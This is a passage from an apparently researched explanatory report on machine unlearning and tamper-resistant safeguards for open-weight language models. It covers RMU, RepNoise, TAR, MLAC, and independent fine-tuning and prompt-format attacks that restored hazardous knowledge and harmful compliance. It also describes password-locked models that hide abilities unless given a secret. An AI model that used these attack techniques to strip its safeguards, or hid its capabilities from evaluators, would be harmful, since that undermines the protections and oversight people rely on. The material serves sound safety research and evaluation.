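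The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years. These pairs could not have been in the pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on them before trying to unlearn them. They also checked directly that the facts were independent. They took a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 percent. Guessing would average 25 percent, and the best of many runs will usually be a little above the average. They could not run this check on the other three datasets because Llama 3 had already learned those facts, so the independence of those facts depends on how Deeb and Roger chose the questions.

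They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. The first, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, random incorrect answer, trains the model on false statements made from the wrong options, such as claims that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 percent.

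They unlearned with plain sentences that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from the questions, but retrained and tested with the multiple-choice questions themselves. A method therefore had to work on the fact itself, not just on one way of asking for it. In each retraining run, the attacker made six passes through T, tried six learning rates, and kept the best score on V.

### What came back

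Deeb and Roger report their results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The test includes retraining the original model, because training on 628 quiz questions can improve any model's score on the rest. Dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after retraining keeps that improvement from being counted as recovered knowledge.

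The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80 percent, an unlearned model that has lost everything still scores 25 percent by guessing, which gives it a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70 percent, or about 83 percent of the original model's margin over guessing.

For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate above 88 percent. Gradient difference and RMU had lowered accuracy substantially before the attack, and random incorrect answer had lowered it less, but retraining brought accuracy close to its original level in every case. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, so the result did not depend on how Deeb and Roger had set up RMU.

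Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods did poorly because the need to preserve general ability, measured on the retain set, limited how strongly they could unlearn. On the Years facts, they ran RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing. After retraining, the model's accuracy on the supposedly forgotten years was still high. Retraining also often restored the facts when they dropped the retain set altogether. To target the unlearning more precisely, they applied gradient difference and random incorrect answer only to the tokens that make up the year, but the results barely changed.

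In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, Roger (2024) concludes that current methods are much closer to refusal training than to removal. Łucki and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion a few weeks earlier by different means. The new evidence is harder to explain away, at least for the dates, because a model that learns when Pac-Man came out cannot infer from it when Juan Carlos took the throne.

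Roger still thinks removal is possible in principle. One of his suggestions is to train a model on many documents containing false information about a dangerous subject, until it can no longer distinguish true information from false. The simplest version of this idea, random incorrect answer, failed. A thorough version could also give honest users false answers.

### The exception for facts added by fine-tuning

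The recovery rate was lower for the invented birthdays than for the other datasets after unlearning with either gradient difference or random incorrect answer, staying below 35 percent. If the original model knew most of the birthdays, this is close to the rate that guessing would give. After RMU, the recovery rate was high for the birthdays too.

In the October 2024 version of Deeb and Roger's paper, a programming error had given some names two different birthdays, and with that dataset retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names, the researchers corrected the data and reran the experiments. Most of the information no longer came back. The published paper explains the error in an appendix and limits the 88 percent finding to knowledge from pretraining.

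Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Alternatively, a model may store random birthdays separately, so that relearning some doesn't help recover others. But the dates in the Years dataset are nearly as isolated and were still recovered, which favors the first explanation. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind and don't generalize from it. They advise other researchers to test unlearning on knowledge from pretraining, because tests on invented facts can make a method look better than it is.

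More recent work on models that handle both images and text suggests the same conclusion. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that knew real faces and landmarks from pretraining and had learned invented ones by fine-tuning. With negative preference optimization at identical settings, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

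Chew and colleagues also prove a result about the price of forgetting. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall. For facts added by fine-tuning, the loss of other knowledge can be zero, since the developer can simply go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, and under certain assumptions, the loss is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\,\gamma}{K} > 0$$

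where μ, K and ε₀ are constants that come from the assumptions. The main term grows with the square of γ, so doubling the required forgetting quadruples that part of the cost. The zero-cost half of the result is less useful than it sounds, because anyone who still has the earlier weights and is content to use them doesn't need unlearning. It does show that a model without the added facts and with all its other knowledge exists. For pretraining facts there may be no such model nearby. However, Chew and colleagues measured how fast scores fell and how much other knowledge suffered, and a falling score can mean hiding as easily as removal.

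Other experiments show that facts added by fine-tuning can survive unlearning. For example, Hu and colleagues recovered invented book titles that had been added this way. But their attacker had other details about the same invented authors, whereas one invented person's birthday has no connection to another's.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for traces inside the model instead of attacking it. They ran texts about the same invented authors, news articles and Harry Potter material through Llama models before and after unlearning. For every major method they tried, linear probes on the unlearned models' activations could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set.

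To measure how much information survives, Goel and colleagues split the mutual information between the original model's activations and membership in the forget set into two parts. They count the part present only in the original model as unlearned, and call the part also present in the unlearned model residual knowledge. Higher residual knowledge correlated with greater vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is cause for concern, but a model with a low value may still retain the knowledge.

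This differs from the quantity Deeb and Roger defined, because Y is now whether a text was in the forget set rather than the answer to a question. Learning that a model was trained on a person's file is itself a privacy breach, but it does not reveal the file's contents. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that unlearning fully erases fine-tuned material, but it does not show whether anyone could recover a particular birthday. How much the exception should reassure us about secrets added in a late training run is a separate question.

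### Birthdays hidden on purpose

A recovery rate near chance could also mean that retraining on T is bad at recovering hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger tested this possibility by building a model that certainly still contained the birthdays.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays, with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98 percent of questions about them correctly. Whatever it had learned about the birthdays was therefore in the first half. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference, an unlearning method, on the second half alone. This could not remove the stored birthdays and could only train the later layers not to output them.

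They also made the hiding selective. Their retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model had to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Selective hiding should be harder for the attack to undo, since training on the people in T might leave the birthdays of the people in V suppressed.

After unlearning, accuracy was 35 percent on the forget set and 82 percent on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised forget-set accuracy to 83 percent. Hiding the facts had taken an extensive search for settings and several attempts, while the attack did not need repeated attempts.

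The attack can recover hidden birthdays, so its failure against ordinary gradient difference is some evidence that that method removed the birthdays rather than hiding them. The evidence is limited because the hidden birthdays came from an artificial setup in which one half of the model suppressed the other. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to hiding that arises naturally. They also tried the attack on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge after a wider search of learning rates.

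### What a failed recovery leaves open

Retraining on T recovers hidden facts in V by undoing something that T and V have in common. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact separately, for instance in a different layer. Retraining on T would then recover only the facts in T, and the test would wrongly count the hidden facts in V as removed.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, came close to building such a model. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so they tried to create several. They divided the WMDP questions into three groups, A, B and C. They first trained the model to suppress A while keeping B and C, then to suppress A and B while keeping C, and finally to suppress all three.

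After retraining on questions from C, a Zephyr-7B model with ordinary RMU scored 43 percent on A, while the model with layered RMU scored 26 percent, about the level of guessing. But when Qian and colleagues retrained the layered model on raw text, text for group C raised its score on A to 36 percent, and text for group B raised it to 44 percent. Some of that gain may be new learning, because the questions were divided into groups at random, and a paper behind a question in one group may also answer a question in another. Still, a tester who retrained only on quiz questions would have been too confident that A was gone. The results also depended on which group was used for retraining. Retraining the layered model on questions from A brought its score on C back to 50 percent, while retraining it on questions from C barely changed its score on A.

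A reader of Roger's post raised the opposite worry, that the test might be too strict. Even if unlearning removed every trace of Harry Potter from a model, the gap left behind might reflect what was removed, and training on a little related text could restore it. Roger replied that developers should not feel safe if an attacker can easily recover the facts from the gap. For example, if unlearning had replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker would notice and reverse the change. By the mutual-information definition, such a gap still contains the information. The worry also barely applies to independent facts, since no amount of text about other events would reveal the exact year of an event.

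The test also can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because it needs facts that can't be worked out from one another. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since knowledge that is hard enough to extract might be safe to leave in place. They still prefer to aim for removal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard extraction is.

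Roger himself raised the objection that matters most for released weights, which concerns password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a secret password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone who tested such a model without the password would conclude that it lacked the ability.

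Fine-tuning usually exposed the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of the performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked them with different passwords. Fine-tuning was less reliable when the attacker had only poor examples.

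Retraining on T depends on models being vulnerable to fine-tuning. Roger asks what would happen if someone made models truly resistant to it. A developer could then build a model that showed no knowledge of a dangerous subject unless the prompt contained a password. Attackers with full access to the weights but no password could not extract the knowledge. The test would detect no information in the weights, although the developer could retrieve all of it with the password.

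Roger then supposes that a developer uses the same technique without installing a password, and that nobody can extract the knowledge. He says he would still be afraid that the knowledge was there. A failed attack is good evidence of removal only if fine-tuning reliably uncovers what a model hides, so the more a method resists fine-tuning, the less a tester learns from a failed attack.

This would be a problem for a laboratory that wanted both protections. If it used a tamper-resistant method on weights trained on secrets and its testers recovered nothing, they could not tell whether the secrets had been removed or only hidden well. In 2024, Roger did not expect the problem to arise in practice. He thought good resistance to fine-tuning was hopeless against an attacker with the weights and decent resources, and that even a little effort by the attacker would be enormously effective.

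## The first training methods that claimed tamper resistance, 2022 to 2024

Despite Roger's pessimism, other researchers had been trying since 2022 to make released weights resist fine-tuning. They wanted a model to keep doing badly on hazardous questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it, whereas the unlearning methods described so far train a model to do badly on them at the moment of release.

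### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed releasing models that are easy to use for permitted tasks and hard to adapt to a harmful one. They called this task blocking. Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of an untrained one with random weights. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, they define the gain as

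$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here θ is the released weights, θ_r is random weights, D_n is the attacker's examples, f is a fine-tuning method, and M is the score on the harmful task. The maximum means the attacker may try many fine-tuning runs and keep the best. The block succeeds if the gain is zero or less.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) nests one training process inside another. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the copy now does the task and changes the original weights so that the copy would have done worse. A second term in the training loss preserves skill on a permitted task. Meta-learning researchers had used the same nested structure for the opposite purpose, to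 find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with neutral ones because even an untrained model could otherwise learn from ten examples to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy. They gave the attacker 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings, and the blocked model still learned gender no better than an untrained one. An older technique that removes gender information without simulating an attack gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

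In a task with two possible answers, a model trained to be as wrong as possible may simply swap the labels, which an attacker can swap back. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker correct for swapped labels, which improved the blocking slightly.

The demonstration used one tiny model and blocked one task. The developer had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues left stronger attacks, including those that use adapter layers, to later work. Adapter layers are small trainable additions to a frozen model and work much like LoRA.

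### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, tried to make models tamper-resistant without simulating attacks. They assume the attacker has the weights and the defender can no longer intervene. A defense works if the attacker needs more training steps than they can run. The model should also keep its general abilities, resist harmful examples the defender never saw, and remain trainable on harmless tasks.

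Their method, RepNoise, makes this sum small:

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta \, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, the middle term measures how far the model's activations on harmful answers are from random noise, and the last is gradient ascent on harmful answers. α and β set the balance between them. Rosati and colleagues argue that gradient ascent alone mostly breaks the connection between the activations and the output. The activations still contain much information about the harmful text, so an attacker only has to reconnect them. If the activations look like noise for any harmful text, there should be little left to reconnect. RMU also scrambles activations, but it pushes them toward a single point at one layer, while RepNoise works on every layer.

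RepNoise was tested on the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using a classifier that rates answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful questions and answers raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to more than 0.7. The RepNoise model never scored above 0.13 across the six main attacks. Without the noise term, the defense failed against every attack that used 10,000 examples. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score by one point, and the model learned new harmless tasks as well as the original did.

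In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise with some layers frozen. Freezing roughly the last third of the layers made little difference to the defense, but freezing the first ten or so left the model as easy to attack as the undefended one. The protection therefore depended on changes to the early layers.

Rosati and colleagues' own tests also showed that RepNoise's protection was narrow. It held against kinds of harm left out of the defense, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. Another set of harmful questions could break it, as could higher learning rates and more data. First training the model on one harmless dataset raised its score after a later attack from 0.08 to 0.27. At three learning rates, the attacked model scored zero but no longer wrote fluent text. Rosati and colleagues called RepNoise the first effective defense of its kind, but wrote that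 it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists several limitations.

These experiments mostly measured whether a model would give harmful answers, and a classifier can rate an answer as harmful even if its facts are wrong. Rosati and colleagues also used linear probes on the model's internal representations, and the probes were less accurate at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones after RepNoise. But recognizing a dangerous topic is different from knowing facts about it, and Deeb and Roger later recovered facts from a model treated with RepNoise.

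### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) applied the idea of simulated attacks to hazardous knowledge in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has two stages.

In the first stage, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors at every layer. The model also trains on harmless text at the same time to preserve its other abilities.

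The second stage repeats a cycle 750 times. In the inner loop, the program attacks a copy of the current model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. For biology, it chooses among six attacks that differ in their data and learning rate. Some use hazardous text throughout, while others start with harmless text and switch to hazardous text partway. At intervals during the attack, the program measures how uncertain the copy's predictions are on separate hazardous text. In the outer loop, it adjusts the current model's weights so that an attacked copy would be more uncertain.

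The whole objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the model still does badly on hazardous text after an attack. 𝔼 averages over the simulated attacks. The second term applies to the model before any attack. It combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations on that text from their values at the start of the second stage. The two λs are the weights of the terms, and Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance term four times the weight of the other.

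The first term is hard to minimize because the program needs to know how changing the original weights would affect the model after 64 steps of fine-tuning. If δ(θ) is the change that the attack makes to the weights, and θ′ = θ + δ(θ) is the result, then the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \, L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \big(I + J\big)^{\top} \, \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

I is the identity matrix, and J describes how the attack's changes to the weights would differ if the attack started from slightly different weights. For a model with eight billion weights, J would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. A program could avoid writing out J, but it would still have to trace J's effect back through every step of the attack.

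TAR treats J as zero, a shortcut known as a first-order approximation. It finds the direction that would reduce the loss at the attacked weights and moves the original weights in that direction. This assumes that the attack would make the same changes from a slightly different starting point. The assumption is rough, but it makes the method practical to run. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their models on eight high-end graphics processors. They also saved computation by measuring the loss at several points along each simulated attack, so one 64-step run also covered several shorter attacks.

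### Why entropy worked better than a flipped loss

MLAC's outer loop flips the sign of the attacker's loss, which in a language model is the cross-entropy, the same −log p that gradient ascent flips. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again in later steps, so an attacker could get past the defense by continuing to train. The flipped loss can also make training diverge, but the early spike appeared even when they capped the flipped loss.

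They replaced it with the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_v is the probability the model assigns to v. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76. The tamper-resistance loss is negative entropy, so minimizing it pushes the attacked model toward uniform next-token predictions.

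With entropy in the outer loop, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step, not just the early ones. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high level, whereas flipping the loss had only raised the point where the attacker started. Maximizing entropy may also avoid leaving a consistent error that an attacker might be able to reverse. Cross-entropy can be high because a model is confidently wrong, as with the swapped labels in MLAC, but a model at maximum entropy prefers no token to any other.

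The resistance lasted well beyond the 64 steps of the attacks simulated in training. In a 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and never went below 7. At a loss of 7, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 1,100. In under 20 steps, the same attack on a model unlearned with LLMU brought the loss down to the range where knowledge usually returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared training with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the longer ones tended to produce higher and longer-lasting plateaus in the attacker's loss.

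### What TAR achieved on Llama 3

The scores below come from the version that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published at the ICLR conference. The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for chemistry and cybersecurity. The general knowledge scores come from MMLU, excluding subjects related to the blocked field.

| Llama-3-8B, percent correct | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
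|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defense | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP, RMU before attack | 31.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| WMDP, RMU after attack | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| WMDP, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, no defense | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

Random guessing scores 25 percent. In biology, the attacked RMU model's margin above that was about 88 percent of the undefended model's, and the attacked TAR model's was about 22 percent. In chemistry, the attacked TAR model scored close to the guessing rate. The chemistry and cybersecurity results are weaker evidence than the biology result because the undefended model knew less about those subjects.

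Earlier tests on the biology model showed that both stages matter. Random Mapping alone lowered the score to 27.3 percent, but attacks raised it back to an average of 59.4 percent. The second stage alone left the score at about 47 percent before and after attack. With both stages, the score was 24.0 percent before attack and 31.3 percent after.

Users could still adapt the models to harmless work. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 56.7 to 64.2 percent, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0 percent. This fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate used in many of the attacks, so it was a mild test of whether harmless fine-tuning might weaken the safeguard.

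Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama 3. The MLAC model averaged 50.6 percent on biology after attack, and its general knowledge score fell to 49.1 percent, so TAR did better on both measures. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After five attacks on TAR's refusal model, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. A RepNoise model based on Llama 2 did no better than ordinary refusal training.

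### The price and the gaps

TAR lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across the three fields, about a quarter of the undefended model's margin over guessing. In biology, RMU lowered it by 1.5 points. Giving the tamper-resistance term less weight preserved more general knowledge but made TAR less resistant to attack. With equal weights in the earlier tests, the general knowledge score was 62.5 percent instead of 54.9, but the biology score after attack was 40.8 percent instead of 31.3.

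The most serious weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues reported was to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which they tested using LoRA. The simulated attacks during training had all changed every weight, and the resistance did not extend to attacks that trained only small corrections to the weights. LoRA is also the method an attacker with little money would probably choose.

An average can hide this kind of failure, which matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. If two of the 26 biology attacks fully restored the score of 70.5 percent and the other 24 left it at 32.3 percent, the average would still be 35.2 percent.

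Tamirisa and colleagues expected that later work could easily fix the LoRA problem, because they had fixed a similar one. An early version of TAR failed when an attacker trained on harmless and hazardous text in sequence. The biology score under that attack fell from 63.9 to 24.7 percent once they added such an attack to the simulations. The fix helped against other attacks too, and the average over all attacks fell from 50.2 to 31.3 percent. The result also shows how much the protection depended on which attacks the developer had thought to simulate.

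Many of the test attacks were also similar to one another. Of the 26 biology attacks, 20 used the same hazardous dataset and differed only in settings such as the learning rate, the batch size or the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes). Some of the simulated attacks had also used that dataset. No test attack used a learning rate above 0.00004, the highest rate in the simulations, although RepNoise had already shown that a higher rate can defeat a defense. Two of the attacks, however, used hazardous biology text that had not been used in TAR's training.

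In their published threat model, Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but can run only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, for example 500. With 64 passages per step and about 256 tokens per passage, the attacker trains on about eight million tokens, less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. The threat model excludes attackers who would use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

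That exclusion makes sense for biology in published papers but not for classified facts, because someone without the documents can't learn their contents by training a new model, however much they spend. The released weights might be their only source, and a foreign government might pay far more for the secrets than 500 steps of fine-tuning would cost.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and describe it as a supplement to other protections. They tested it only against fine-tuning, not other ways of altering a model, and note that the training would take much more compute for larger models.

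### What changed between the versions

In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported tests against 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. In the version published at ICLR, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and reported 26 attacks of 500 steps each. They also revised the abstract, where they had called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", to say that progress on it is possible. Independent testers began publishing their own results on these defenses in December 2024, between the two versions.

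The scores changed much less. TAR's average after attack went from 31.3 to 35.2 percent in biology, from 27.6 to 27.1 in chemistry and from 29.5 to 28.6 in cybersecurity. The new attacks were shorter but not simply easier, since they recovered more from the older methods. One simple unlearning method's biology average rose from 57.2 percent after the first set of attacks to 66.0 percent after the second. The published version dropped the claim about long attacks, which matters because an attacker who has a copy of the weights can always train for longer.

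## What independent testers found in those methods, December 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton University and Google posted *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which reran attacks that TAR and RepNoise had supposedly survived. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and RepNoise turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise. The researchers chose these two defenses because the developers had stated which attacks each should withstand, so a tester could tell when one had failed. They started from the developers' own models, data and code. Small changes to the attacks, some as minor as reordering the training text, defeated both defenses.

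### The same attacks in a different order

A fine-tuning program normally shuffles its training text, and a number called the random seed determines the order. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, even if everything else is the same.

The RepNoise developers' code always used the training text in the same order and took the model's most probable answer, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores under those conditions, then turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the most successful run made the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama 2.

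Qi and colleagues also ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model five times each. Each attack fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 1,000 steps. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45 percent. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, but the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for the undefended model.

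TAR's developers had meant to shuffle the text, but a software library replaced their seeds with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, as a result, the test attacks had only used text orders that also occurred in TAR's training. The first published scores therefore partly measured TAR's resistance to text sequences from its training.

An attacker can repeat a run as often as they like and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

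$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67 percent chance of working at least once in five runs and an 89 percent chance in ten. The attacker can usually tell when a run has worked because the training loss falls instead of staying high.

In the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency. An attack on TAR could succeed or fail depending on the random starting condition. TAR still resisted tampering better than models without safeguards did, but Zhang considers the variability a critical risk because one successful attack is enough for someone to misuse the model.

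### Why some attacks on TAR failed

Qi and colleagues found that in the attacks that tended to fail, the training loss jumped in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. A broken model fails biology questions along with everything else, so a low score after an attack is weak evidence that the knowledge was absent.

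The developers' own results fit this explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues found that attacked TAR models that still did badly on hazardous questions also did badly on general knowledge. They considered this acceptable because they saw keeping the model useful after an attack as the attacker's responsibility.

If the trouble lies in the first steps, an attacker can take smaller ones. Practitioners often begin training with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Qi and colleagues used a warmup of 100 steps, where the original attacks had used 30 or none, and then lowered the rate again along a cosine curve:

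$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{100} & t \le 100 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{\pi\,(t-100)}{900}\right) & 100 < t \le 1000 \end{cases}$$

Here t is the step number and η_max is the highest learning rate, 0.00002, the same as in the original attacks. The first step uses a hundredth of that rate. With this schedule, the jump mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack largely restored the biology score every time.

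The new schedule needed no noticeable extra computation. Qi and colleagues estimate that the whole attack takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. They used four H100 processors, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at a tenth of that speed the attack would take less than 40 minutes.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model only on ordinary biology from the retain set, because the model might learn the answers from hazardous text. This too restored most of the score, whether they used the developers' code or their own. They conclude that TAR had not removed the knowledge.

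The retain-set attack is a less clean test than the ten-example attack on RMU, because it used about 42,000 passages of biology, enough to teach a model something new. But TAR's biology model had also become worse at the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text restored those scores too. This is harder to explain as new learning. Biology papers do not teach cybersecurity, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

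### RepNoise and a hundred harmless examples

Qi and colleagues also attacked RepNoise with text that contained nothing harmful. In one test, they fine-tuned the model on 100 examples that taught it to play an "absolutely obedient agent" but included no malicious requests. In another, they used 100 ordinary questions and answers from a public dataset, chosen by a method for finding harmless examples that weaken safeguards. Either set brought back most of the model's harmful answers, using about as much computation as the original attacks.

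Like the original tests, these measured compliance with harmful requests more than knowledge of specific facts. But a hundred examples that never mention a harmful subject are very unlikely to have taught the model to answer questions about it.

The original tests of RepNoise had also used a flawed attack. Training programs pad short texts with filler tokens to make all the texts in a batch equally long, and they normally ignore the filler when computing the loss. The developers' code counted it, so the attack partly trained the model to predict filler. Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program and computed the loss only on the answers. Their attack broke the defense more consistently.

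Qi and colleagues found a second flaw in the data. About three-quarters of the test questions also appeared in the examples that the developers had used to train and attack the model. When Qi's team repeated the experiment with separate examples, the RepNoise model again did no better than the undefended one.

### A change of prompt format

Qi and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge in TAR's first public biology model without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and takes the answer letter that the model rates most probable. The model scored 24.0 percent on this test, about the level of guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format. The model now tended to reply in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the option given in each reply. The model scored above 45 percent by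 either method.

An even smaller change had a similar effect. Llama 3 has a special token that marks the beginning of a text, which the standard test leaves out. Adding it raised the score from 24.0 to 39.8 percent, with scoring still based only on the answer letters. Anyone who could send the model questions could have exploited this, so the weakness would have mattered even if the weights had stayed private.

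The developers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), had already announced on October 14, 2024, in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, that they had found contaminated data in their retain set and trained a new model. The retain set had contained a lot of material that the model was meant to forget, so training had preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. Qi and colleagues tested the new model in four prompt formats, and it scored between 24 and 28 percent in each. The attacks with new seeds and with warmup, described above, were also on this corrected model.

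The correction made the model's answers to basic biology questions less coherent. When Qi and colleagues asked the new model "What is microbiology?", it produced a jumble of computer code and word fragments in several languages. They also posed 100 basic biology questions and measured the answers' perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the new one.

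Both TAR models had also lost abilities that have nothing to do with biology.

| Score in percent | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

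The developers had used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduced the model's general ability, and a loss of about ten points might be acceptable in exchange for strong protection. But a model can answer an MMLU question by choosing one of four letters. In the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests it has to write a coherent answer, and the TAR models often could not. The corrected model also answered more harmful requests than the original, perhaps because the new training had weakened Llama 3's earlier training to refuse them.

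### How averages hide a successful attack

TAR's headline results were averages over many attacks. Suppose that 25 attacks leave a model at 25 percent, the level of guessing, and one attack restores it to 65 percent. The average is

$$\frac{25 \times 25 + 65}{26} \approx 26.5$$

This looks like an almost perfect defense, yet anyone who uses the one successful attack gets a model that knows most of the answers.

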